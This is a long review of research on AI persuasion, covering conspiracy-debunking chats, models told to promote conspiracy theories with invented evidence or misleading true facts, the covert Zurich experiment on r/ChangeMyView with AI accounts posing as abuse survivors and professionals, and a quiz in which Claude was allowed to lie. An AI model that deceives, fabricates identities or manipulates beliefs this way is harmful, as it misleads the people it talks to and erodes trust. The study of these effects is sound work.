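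Their own study of antisemitic theories provides a more direct comparison. It included 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. These theories are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice and group identity, so they should be especially hard to shift. In one of three conditions, participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to debunk the theory. A second group discussed working from home with the model, and a third only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it.

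After the debunking conversation, belief was 13.1 points lower than in the control group and 9.3 points lower than in the group that read the statement. The statement alone reduced belief by only about 4 points, less than a third of the full effect. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because the group that read the statement also had no conversation. But it helps rule out the possibility that participants lowered their ratings to please the researchers. The statement made the researchers' view of the belief obvious, so a wish to please them should have lowered ratings in that group too.

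The conversations did not significantly change attitudes towards Jews in the sample as a whole, but among the 266 people who began with unfavorable views, ratings of Jews rose 7.3 points more than in the control group. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories less among people with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

About five weeks later, 896 participants answered again. Rabb and colleagues estimated retention, the share of the immediate effect that was still measurable, at 49%. Among those who had talked to the debunking model, average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight after it, then rose to 70.3 at the follow-up, so the group kept about four-fifths of its initial drop. The researchers attribute most of the lost effect to a decline in the control group's belief over the same period. The effect lasted less well than in the 2024 study, which found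 no measurable decay over two months, although the two teams calculated persistence differently. A simple comparison of the groups at the follow-up still showed lower belief in the theories, but no significant improvement in attitudes among those who had begun with unfavorable views.

Facts are scarcer when an event has only just happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about these events took part, and that the conversations still reduced those beliefs. The researchers used Google's Gemini models and instructed them to admit when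 there was too little evidence for a conclusion and to encourage people to examine their own reasoning. The results suggest that a model doesn't need decades of published rebuttals to draw on.

### Models that promote conspiracy theories

All of these experiments used models to argue against conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can argue for them just as well. They recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments and asked each to name a theory they were unsure about. Each participant then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against that theory. Because participants were undecided, the model had about as much room to raise their belief as to lower it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

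In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o after removing almost all of its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time had about the same effects. One participant rated the likelihood that the government uses aircraft trails to control behavior at 49%, then at 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

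The table shows the average change in belief from before to after the conversation, in points on the 0–100 scale. The experiments had no control group for comparison because beliefs in the control groups of earlier studies of this kind had barely changed.

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
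| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, false theories were about as easy to promote as to debunk, but debunking produced very large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

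Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and hardly changed its power to debunk them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not, and it often argued against the theory once it began to present accurate facts. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

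Some effect remained because true statements can mislead. A model can stress suspicious details and leave out the context that explains them, which is called paltering. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of the model's claims supporting conspiracy theories were accurate, and conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief. Fact-checking each sentence separately would often find no errors. Experiments in 2025 had already linked persuasiveness to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, and these results suggest that people respond to such claims without being able to tell which are true.

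The fourth experiment used four of the most capable models available at the time, with their normal safeguards, and gave them permission to invent evidence. Three of them mostly did as instructed. The automated fact-check rated as false 41% of the claims that Claude Opus 4.6 made in favor of theories, 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But when GPT-5.2 was told to argue for a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. On average, people who talked to it in that condition believed their theory 14 points less afterwards. The difference probably reflects choices by the models' developers, since the other three models were quite capable of persuading.

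After each conversation in which the model promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this correction reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in the aircraft trails theory had reached 99% ended at 10%. The correction came immediately for ethical reasons, so the experiments didn't measure how long a false belief would last without one. Outside a laboratory, few people would receive a correction so soon or so closely matched to what they had just heard.

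Participants in the first two experiments rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking model's. But participants rated the debunking model higher in the pooled data from all four experiments, which included only conversations where the model had followed its instructions, so the evidence on which model people prefer is mixed.

Debunking and promoting conversations differed much more in their effects on what people would say in public than in their effects on what people believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publish a post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. Promoting conversations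 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised the share who would post in favor by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about claims that might embarrass them in public. However, the posts were mock ones, so nobody had to defend them to friends or followers.

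## The unauthorized Reddit experiment, 2024–2025

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI persuaders on people who had not signed up for a study, unlike the mostly paid participants in the experiments described so far. The team ran accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView that posed as ordinary users and posted arguments written by language models. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short draft without named authors, the team claimed that the models were three to six times as persuasive as human users. That ratio depends heavily on which human comments the team counted and which posts it left out.

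### How the forum works

Users of r/ChangeMyView post opinions for others to challenge. The forum dates from 2013 and had nearly four million members at the time of the experiment. Every direct reply must challenge at least part of the opinion, although replies further down the thread may agree with it. The poster must respond within three hours. They can award a delta (∆) to any comment that changes their view, even partly, and the forum displays each user's delta count next to their name.

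Deltas let researchers measure persuasion in the ordinary use of a website. Posters choose their own topics, receive no payment, and don't know they are being studied, so they don't adjust their answers to please a researcher.

### What the team did

The team handled each new post in five steps:

1. The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, when the training data of the oldest model ended.
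2. Software assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, and kept the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them.
3. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. Another model compared the candidates in pairs, in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
5. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than 10.

According to the team, a researcher also reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

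In the generic condition, the models saw only the title and text of the post. In the personalized condition, a separate model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models writing the replies received these guesses. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the third condition, called "community aligned", the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment.

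The table shows the share of comments that earned a delta in each condition and how that share ranks among those of individual human users. The team calculated a share for everyone who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. It counted these users as experts if they had also received at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Who wrote the comments | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
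|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
| Models, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Models, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Humans | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

Personalized comments outperformed generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points. With about 160 posts in each condition, that is a difference of roughly two deltas, so the experiment gives no sign that the guesses about posters helped. The earlier GPT-4 debates were too small to settle whether personalization helps. Training on winning human comments seems to have made the model less persuasive, although that condition also used one model instead of three.

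### Which humans the models beat

The team assigned posts to the three conditions at random, so it could compare the conditions fairly. But it did not randomize whether a post received an AI comment or a human one. The 2.7% comes from people who chose which posts to comment on, so differences between their results and the models' may have causes other than skill.

One cause is a difference in effort. The 2.7% is an average over all human comments that replied directly to a post. The forum requires such comments to challenge the poster's view, but a single dismissive sentence can do that. The models wrote a full argument every time. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the AI comments after the forum's moderators released them, and found a median length of 226 words. The team that ran the experiment did not report how long the human comments were, or compare the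 models only with people who had written at similar length.

Each of the models' comments had also won the four-round tournament among 16 drafts. This is a realistic way to use a language model, because extra drafts cost almost nothing. But the results apply to an elaborate system, and a single reply from GPT-4o or Claude might have done worse.

A less obvious problem is that the human average gives more weight to posts with more comments. Suppose one post attracts 80 human comments and another attracts 20, and each poster awards two deltas. Human comments earn four deltas out of 100, or 4%. A persuader who is exactly as good as everyone else and comments once on each post has a 2.5% chance on the first and a 10% chance on the second, an average of 6.25%. They appear more than one and a half times as persuasive as the average human only because of the weighting. The AI accounts nearly always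 commented once per thread, so the published comparison could have this bias. Estimating its size would require the number of human comments on each post.

The team ruled out some other explanations. Early comments are more likely to be read, and the accounts usually replied within minutes, but the models' lead remained after the team adjusted for the time between a post and each comment. It also held across topics and levels of reading difficulty. These checks don't address effort, the selection of drafts or the number of competing comments.

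The percentiles are a fairer comparison than the claim of "three to six times" because they leave out people who rarely comment. The definition of an expert also uses deltas earned before the year in which the team measured success, so it does not simply pick out users who had a lucky year. Three-quarters of experts earned deltas on fewer than about 9% of their comments. The personalized models' 18% is therefore at least twice the rate of a typical expert, a big lead but much smaller than the 6.7-fold gap with the average comment.

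Some of the "experts" in this ranking may have been very active rather than especially persuasive, since a user can collect 30 deltas by commenting thousands of times. The models' rates are also uncertain. At 13%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the personalized condition would rank between the 75th and 96th percentiles among experts. However, the models' task was probably harder, because humans could choose posts on which they had something to say, while the models had to answer whichever posts passed the initial screening.

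### Deleted posts and the 7.7%

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts during the period the draft covers, but the team analyzed only 478. It discarded the other 583, or 55%, because those posts had since been deleted.

Leaving out deleted posts may be reasonable, because the author of a post that disappears within minutes has little chance to award a delta. But if posters who were annoyed or unconvinced deleted their posts more often, the remaining posts would make the models look more persuasive than they were. The team did not report why posts disappeared, how many disappeared in each condition, or whether it also excluded deleted posts from the human average.

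The models' success rate is lower when calculated from the total number of comments. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or 7.7%. This is less than half the rates for the personalized and generic conditions, and also lower than the rate for the community-aligned condition.

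The two sets of figures measure different things. If the three conditions were the same size, the rates in the draft imply about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts, or 14.6%. If the 583 deleted posts had earned no deltas, the rate over all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, which is below 7.7%.

| What is counted | Deltas | Number of posts or comments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that the team analyzed | about 70 | 478 | 14.6% |
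| All posts in the draft, if deleted ones earned none | about 70 | 1,061 | 6.6% |
| All comments by the accounts | 137 | 1,783 | 7.7% |

That leaves about 67 deltas from comments that the team did not analyze. Some may have come from deleted posts, and others from the more than 700 comments that the draft does not cover. Few of those comments can have been follow-up replies, because the 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed studied were spread over 1,515 threads. Many may have been posted after the team wrote the draft, which described the experiment as still running. Some were posted in other forums, since the released comments came from five Reddit forums.

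So the 7.7% shows how much the result depends on the deleted posts, but not that the team miscalculated. If all of those posts counted as failures and were spread evenly across the conditions, the personalized rate would fall from 18.0% to 8.1%, the generic rate from 16.8% to 7.6% and the community-aligned rate from 9.0% to 4.1%. These pessimistic estimates are all still above the human average of 2.7%. But the personalized rate would be three times the human average instead of 6.7 times, and it would fall below the 75th percentile among experts if the experts' own rates stayed the same.

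### What a delta records

A delta can mean that someone abandoned an opinion, conceded one point or just appreciated a good argument. In the team's own example, a poster argued that schools should pay more to teachers of subjects with staff shortages. The poster gave one delta while thanking a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, and another to someone who suggested paying all teachers more. Neither reply shows that the poster had rejected the original proposal.

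Posters can also award deltas out of politeness, since they have publicly invited others to change their minds and a delta is a friendly way to end a discussion. This applies to human commenters as well, so it doesn't explain the models' lead unless the models were better at winning goodwill than at changing opinions. The team did not contact the posters again, so we don't know how many of the changes lasted.

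People who ask for counterarguments may also be easier to persuade than people who do not. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views whenever the topic came up, and shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations. Some forum members also questioned whether the team could be sure that the posters it persuaded were human.

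### Invented identities

The models often wrote as people with personal experience of the topic. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted another that criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder found others that posed as doctors, lawyers, veterans and a former surrogate mother. It also reported that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, which raises doubts about the team's review for harmful content.

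Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the released comments and checked a sample of the labels by hand. They found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a personal identity, which could be as ordinary as working in technology. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as studies or laws. In earlier research on the same forum, most human counterarguments made no such appeals to authority, although that research looked at different threads.

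The Decoder suggested that invented identities were part of the personalized condition. But if each condition supplied about a third of the comments, that condition alone could not account for the 42.9% with invented identities, so models must have invented identities in other conditions too.

The invented identities also complicate the comparison with humans, because honest commenters have relevant personal experience for only a few topics, whereas the models could invent a relevant past for any post. Some human users probably lie as well, but nobody knows how many. The released data do not show which condition or model produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas. The models may therefore have succeeded partly through deception as well as through better arguments.

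The team reported that forum users never said they suspected its comments came from AI. However, Reddit had removed 21 of the team's 34 accounts by the time the moderators told the forum about the experiment.

### How the matter ended

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had finished posting. It apologized for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission if the team had asked.

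The CMV Mod Team (2025) described the experiment publicly on April 26 in *META*, objecting that nobody had consented to it or to having their posting history analyzed. The moderators wrote that the university's ethics commission had authorized arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers had switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything.

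According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the team told the model that profiled users not to worry about ethics or privacy, falsely claiming that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding, and the team went ahead.

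After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the project's lead researcher but declined to oppose publication, saying the project had produced important insights and the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed that the risk was low. In comments reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, she called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people would no longer trust that they were arguing with humans, a trust the forum depends on. The researchers maintained that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

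Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote on April 28 that the experiment was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and would send formal legal demands to the university and the team. Within days, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish their results. It also promised to investigate, and said its ethics committee would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. By April 30, the team's online draft was no longer publicly available, although Retraction Watch had saved a copy.

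More than a year later, Jaidka and Ahmed still described the researchers as unknown. The team withdrew its work before any journal had reviewed it, so the only account of its results is a short draft. Other researchers can read the comments but cannot recalculate the rates, because they don't know which condition produced each comment.

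## Models against paid persuaders, and the pooled evidence, 2025

The Reddit experiment compared models with people who had picked which posts to answer and may have put little effort into their replies. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues avoided both problems. Software randomly assigned quiz takers to a human persuader or a model, and the human persuaders could earn money by succeeding. The first version appeared in May 2025 under the title *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The 2026 revision is more cautious. Its title is about when and why models are more persuasive, and it adds a follow-up in which a second model did less well.

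### How the quiz worked

On 10 February 2025, 888 Americans took a quiz of ten questions and another 354 acted as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 worked alone. The questions came from three sets of 18:

- Trivia questions asked whether a statement was true, for example that Canberra is the capital of Australia.
- "Illusion" questions offered a real answer and an invented one, such as *The Scream* and "The Ballet of the Swan" for Edvard Munch's famous painting.
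- Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks ahead, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the quiz.

For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Persuaders knew the correct answer, or the recent trend if the question was a forecast. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They had two to three minutes per question, and each side had to write at least two messages.

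Claude's instructions described the quiz as a role-playing game that the quiz taker had agreed to. They allowed Claude to lie, told it never to admit which side it was on, and asked for a casual style with occasional typos. Claude's safeguards did not stop it from misleading people under these instructions. When it had to argue that Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle*, it told one quiz taker that the ship was the *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the builder's favorite breed of dog.

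Every participant earned £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders, about one in seven, received another £10, which averaged about £1.40 across all the human persuaders. The 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader also received an extra £10. The bonus gave persuaders more reason to try than the flat fee in the GPT-4 debates, but they were ordinary crowd workers with no track record in persuasion.

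### Compliance and accuracy

Overall, quiz takers complied with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. But the 50% baseline doesn't apply to correct and wrong answers separately. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so without any persuasion they would have chosen the answer an honest persuader recommended about 70% of the time and the answer a lying one recommended about 30% of the time.

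| Persuader | Answer argued for | Chose that answer | Answered correctly | Difference from solo quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human | Correct | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human | Wrong | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

The last column is the most useful because it accounts for people who would have got the question wrong anyway. They make up most of the 35.4% whom human liars appeared to fool, and the humans' lies lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points. Claude's lies lowered it by almost twice as much. When Claude argued for the correct answer, it raised accuracy by about one and a half times as much as the humans did.

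The share of quiz takers who complied with honest persuaders differs from the share who answered correctly because of the forecasting questions. On these, Liu and colleagues counted a quiz taker as complying with an honest persuader if the answer followed the recent trend, but they scored accuracy two weeks later by what had happened. The trend correctly predicted 14 of the 18 outcomes.

Relative to how far accuracy could move, Claude was more persuasive when arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones. It achieved about 41% of the possible 30-point gain in accuracy and about 22% of the possible 70-point loss. Its lead over the human persuaders was larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for correct ones (3.5 points), but this doesn't show that it was better at lying than at telling the truth, because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

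The lead for correct answers is also less certain. It fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out 12 easy questions, which more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly. But a different analysis of the remaining 42 questions, which treated each answer separately and allowed for differences between people and questions, found a significant lead. For wrong answers, Claude's lead remained close to 10 points without the easy questions, and Claude succeeded in about half of its attempts.

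Persuaders also raised quiz takers' average confidence, from 66.5% when they worked alone to 75.3% with a human persuader and 78.9% with Claude. But Claude's lies lowered accuracy more than its honest arguments raised it, so quiz takers paired with Claude were slightly less accurate on average than those who worked alone.

The 180 people in the solo group could move on after 20 seconds, whereas people with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question. Some of the gain over the solo group under honest persuasion may therefore come from extra time to think. This doesn't affect the comparison between Claude and the human persuaders, because both groups followed the same rules.

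### A lead that shrank during the quiz

Claude's compliance rate started about 13 points above the human persuaders' and fell by about one point with each question, while theirs stayed level. By the tenth question, Claude's fitted lead was about 4 points.

Nearly all of Claude's decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued against it, which suggests that the quiz taker saw through the lie. Compliance with Claude averaged 72.6% before such a case and 60.5% after it, while compliance with human persuaders barely changed (60.0% and 59.1%). The drop probably isn't just a result of knowledgeable quiz takers being harder to fool and more likely to notice a lie, because that should have produced a similar drop with human persuaders.

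People may also have tired of Claude's style. The researchers had a later Claude model count repeated phrases and rhetorical patterns, and it found an average of 5.3 in Claude's conversations and 3.1 in the humans'. Afterwards, 91% of the quiz takers who had talked to Claude said their partner was an AI, but so did 51% of those who had talked to a human. Those who mistook a human for an AI complied about as much as those who correctly thought their partner was human. This suggests that Claude's writing and arguments mattered more than the belief that it was an AI, although the groups were too small to be sure.

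It is unclear how far the decline would carry over to other settings. Claude argued for a wrong answer on about half the questions, often about facts that people already knew, so they had many chances to notice that it was wrong. They would have far fewer with a persuader arguing a single case on a subject where nobody can look up the right answer.

### A second model without the same lead

In the follow-up study, 374 quiz takers talked to DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 worked alone. The study replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and about conspiracy theories, six true and six false. It had no human persuaders because of time constraints, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study on only the trivia and illusion questions that both studies used. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the assigned answer on these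 questions.

| Persuader | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 94.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 62.6% | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| Human | 59.3% | 89.8% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek was ahead of the humans in every column, but only its lead for wrong answers was statistically significant. Even that result is weaker evidence than the comparison with Claude, because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so DeepSeek and the humans faced different groups of quiz takers. In its own study, DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for the wrong one. That drop is larger than the 15.1 points for Claude, but the questions differed, and the solo group in DeepSeek's study scored higher, at 75.3%, so accuracy had more room to fall.

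Together, the two studies show that a good model in early 2025 could beat paid amateurs at this task, but not that every such model could. Their results agree more on deception than on honest persuasion, partly because people working alone already scored high, which left little room to measure the effect of honest persuasion.

### The "conviction" explanation

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better partly because it expressed more conviction. People tend to assume that a confident speaker knows more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. To measure conviction, the researchers counted hedges ("maybe", "probably"), boosters ("very", "strongly") and maximizers ("absolutely", "completely") in the chats. Human persuaders used hedges about 40% more often than the models did, and the models used more maximizers.

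The researchers then ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's lead its word use might explain. For each kind of word, they measured how much more Claude used it than the humans did and how quiz takers' compliance changed when their persuader used more of it. Multiplying the two results gives the part of the lead that the kind of word might explain. Only maximizers were both more common in Claude's messages and linked to higher compliance. In a model that included all three kinds of words, the length of the chats and their emotional tone, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead.

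That is less than a fifth of the lead, and even that much is doubtful. Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than the humans, or roughly one extra word in a whole quiz. One extra "absolutely" is unlikely to have changed many answers by itself, so the difference probably reflects something else about Claude's writing, as the researchers acknowledge. Their list of maximizers also omits "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published examples, and includes "ultimately", which often expresses no certainty.

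Other results fit the explanation poorly. If conviction persuades people, hedging should have reduced compliance, but it had no measurable effect. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Chat length had a larger estimated effect than maximizers, at 4.8 points, though the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The persuaders' wording was not randomly assigned, so chats with more emphatic language may have differed in other ways too. Later experiments with expert persuaders also count against the explanation.

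### Twelve comparisons and an average near zero

In December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Scientific Reports* comparing the persuasiveness of language models and humans. They searched five databases for studies up to 22 May 2025 and found 112 after removing duplicates, of which only seven qualified. To qualify, a study had to compare texts or conversations from a language model with those from humans, on separate groups, and report enough figures to calculate an effect size. They excluded another four that lacked these figures, after asking the researchers for them without success.

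The seven studies contained 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. Four of the studies were the quiz, the GPT-4 debates, the propaganda experiment and the messages by Bai and colleagues. The other three covered vaccination messages, health stories and political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost half of the participants (8,411) were in the study of political conversations.

The pooled estimate was a Hedges' g of 0.02 in the models' favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If people's answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is an average lead of half a point, with an interval from about 1.2 points in the humans' favor to 2.3 points in the models'. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies with 20,184 participants and found almost the same average (g = 0.01). Restricting the final version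 to peer-reviewed studies raised the estimate to 0.05, which was still not significant.

Hölbling and colleagues also tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results more often than unremarkable ones. In one test they found signs that results differed between small and large studies, but in a second they found no evidence of missing studies. The clearest outlier was a small comparison with a large effect, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4's use of personal information.

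### How the average fits with clear wins

Models were more persuasive than humans in some of the 12 comparisons and less persuasive in others. The average was near zero, but it describes none of the comparisons very well and does not show that models and humans are equally persuasive. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was 76%. The confidence interval of ±0.07 measures only the precision of the average, so the result of the next experiment could easily fall outside it.

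Seven of the 12 comparisons used static messages, and five of those seven tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models several generations behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of them, on vaccination, measured how persuasive readers thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds. A frontier model can therefore be more persuasive than humans in conversation without contradicting the pooled average.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the model, the topic, or the format (conversation or single message). None of the three had a significant effect alone. Results were only 0.05 more favorable to the models in conversations than in single messages, and the difference could easily be chance.

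When the researchers tested all three features together, the results changed. The models' lead over humans was now 0.49 greater in conversations than in single messages, 0.24 smaller for Claude than for GPT-4, and 0.22 smaller in politics than in health. Together, the features explained 82% of the real variation between studies. But the researchers warn that the analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 data points, so it can fit these particular studies closely without revealing a general pattern.

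The design of the studies also makes it hard to separate the effect of conversation from the effects of model and topic. All the comparisons with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and all those with Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were the debates, which the researchers classed as politics, and its single messages were health stories. The estimated benefit of conversation therefore depends on assuming that topics matter equally for every model. The article also counts five conversational comparisons in its list of studies but four in its test of format.

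Another reason to doubt the combined analysis is that its estimates don't match the quiz result. Its baseline is a conversation with GPT-4 about health, for which it estimates a lead of 0.44 over humans. Subtracting 0.27 for a topic other than health or politics, and 0.24 for Claude, gives −0.07 for a comparison like the quiz. That is a slight human advantage, but Claude clearly won the quiz experiment. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 models had a bigger lead over humans than GPT-4 did. This is hard to believe of the models themselves, and probably reflects whom or what they competed against.

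The meta-analysis did not test whether the strength of the human comparator affected the results. GPT-3 was compared with crowd workers in one study and real propaganda in another, and Claude was compared with paid persuaders in the quiz. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey later extended to cover studies up to October 2025, lists other features that affect the results, including the prompt, personalization and whether people know that an AI wrote the text. Seven studies are too few to separate the effects of all these features.

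The pooled evidence suggests that models up to early 2025 had no consistent advantage over humans across tasks. They may still have had one in conversation, and the quiz, which assigned people at random and paid its human persuaders, is better evidence on that question than the pooled average. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is also weak evidence about models released later. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the average rose from a slight disadvantage for the models to about zero. Better models could explain the rise, but newer studies also used conversations more often.

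### Llama against experienced debaters

None of the comparisons in the meta-analysis tested a model against people with a record of winning debates. Belluzzo and colleagues did so in a study presented in May 2026, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model also used in the Reddit experiment as one of three. The model debated 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion and an audience judges them. Each debate had six turns. Five people who did not know which side was the model chose a winner for each debate and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

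Llama won 51.2% of the time. This must be a share of the individual verdicts (256 of 500), since 51.2% of 100 debates is not a whole number. The margin of error would be more than four points either way even if the verdicts were independent, and they were not, because each debate received five. Llama and the human debaters were therefore about equal. Llama's average score ranked sixth out of 21, ahead of 15 of the humans, but each human took part in only about five debates, so the exact ranking could easily have been different.

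The raters scored Llama higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Llama sounded more confident without being more convincing, which is another reason to doubt that conviction explains much of the models' success. The study doesn't refute that explanation, because it tested a different model and its raters were only judging a debate.

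Winning a debate is also different from changing someone's mind. The raters were spectators who saw both sides, whereas participants in the other experiments saw only one. Belluzzo and colleagues asked the raters for their own position before and after reading, and found that they tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether that was Llama or a human. But people already inclined to agree with a side may be more likely to declare it the winner, and without a control group the shifts can't be used to measure a persuasive effect. The debates show that a 2024 model could compete with experienced debaters in an audience's judgement, but not how far either would have moved a person who disagreed with them.

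## Experiments on what makes a model persuasive, 2025

The studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled differed in model, topic and format all at once, so they could not show which of these made a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues varied such features separately in three large experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 19 models and 707 political statements. Their preprint appeared in July 2025, and *Science* published the study that December. The experiments included no human persuaders, so the results can show why one model persuades better than another, but not whether any model outperforms a person.

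### The three experiments

The first experiment compared 13 models of very different sizes. It also included a second round of conversations, all with GPT-4o, which provided data for training models to persuade. The second experiment tested that training, and the third compared recent models, including GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. The study's headline sample of 76,977 is the sum of the participants in each experiment. Prolific's account records show 42,357 different UK adults, so many people took part more than once.

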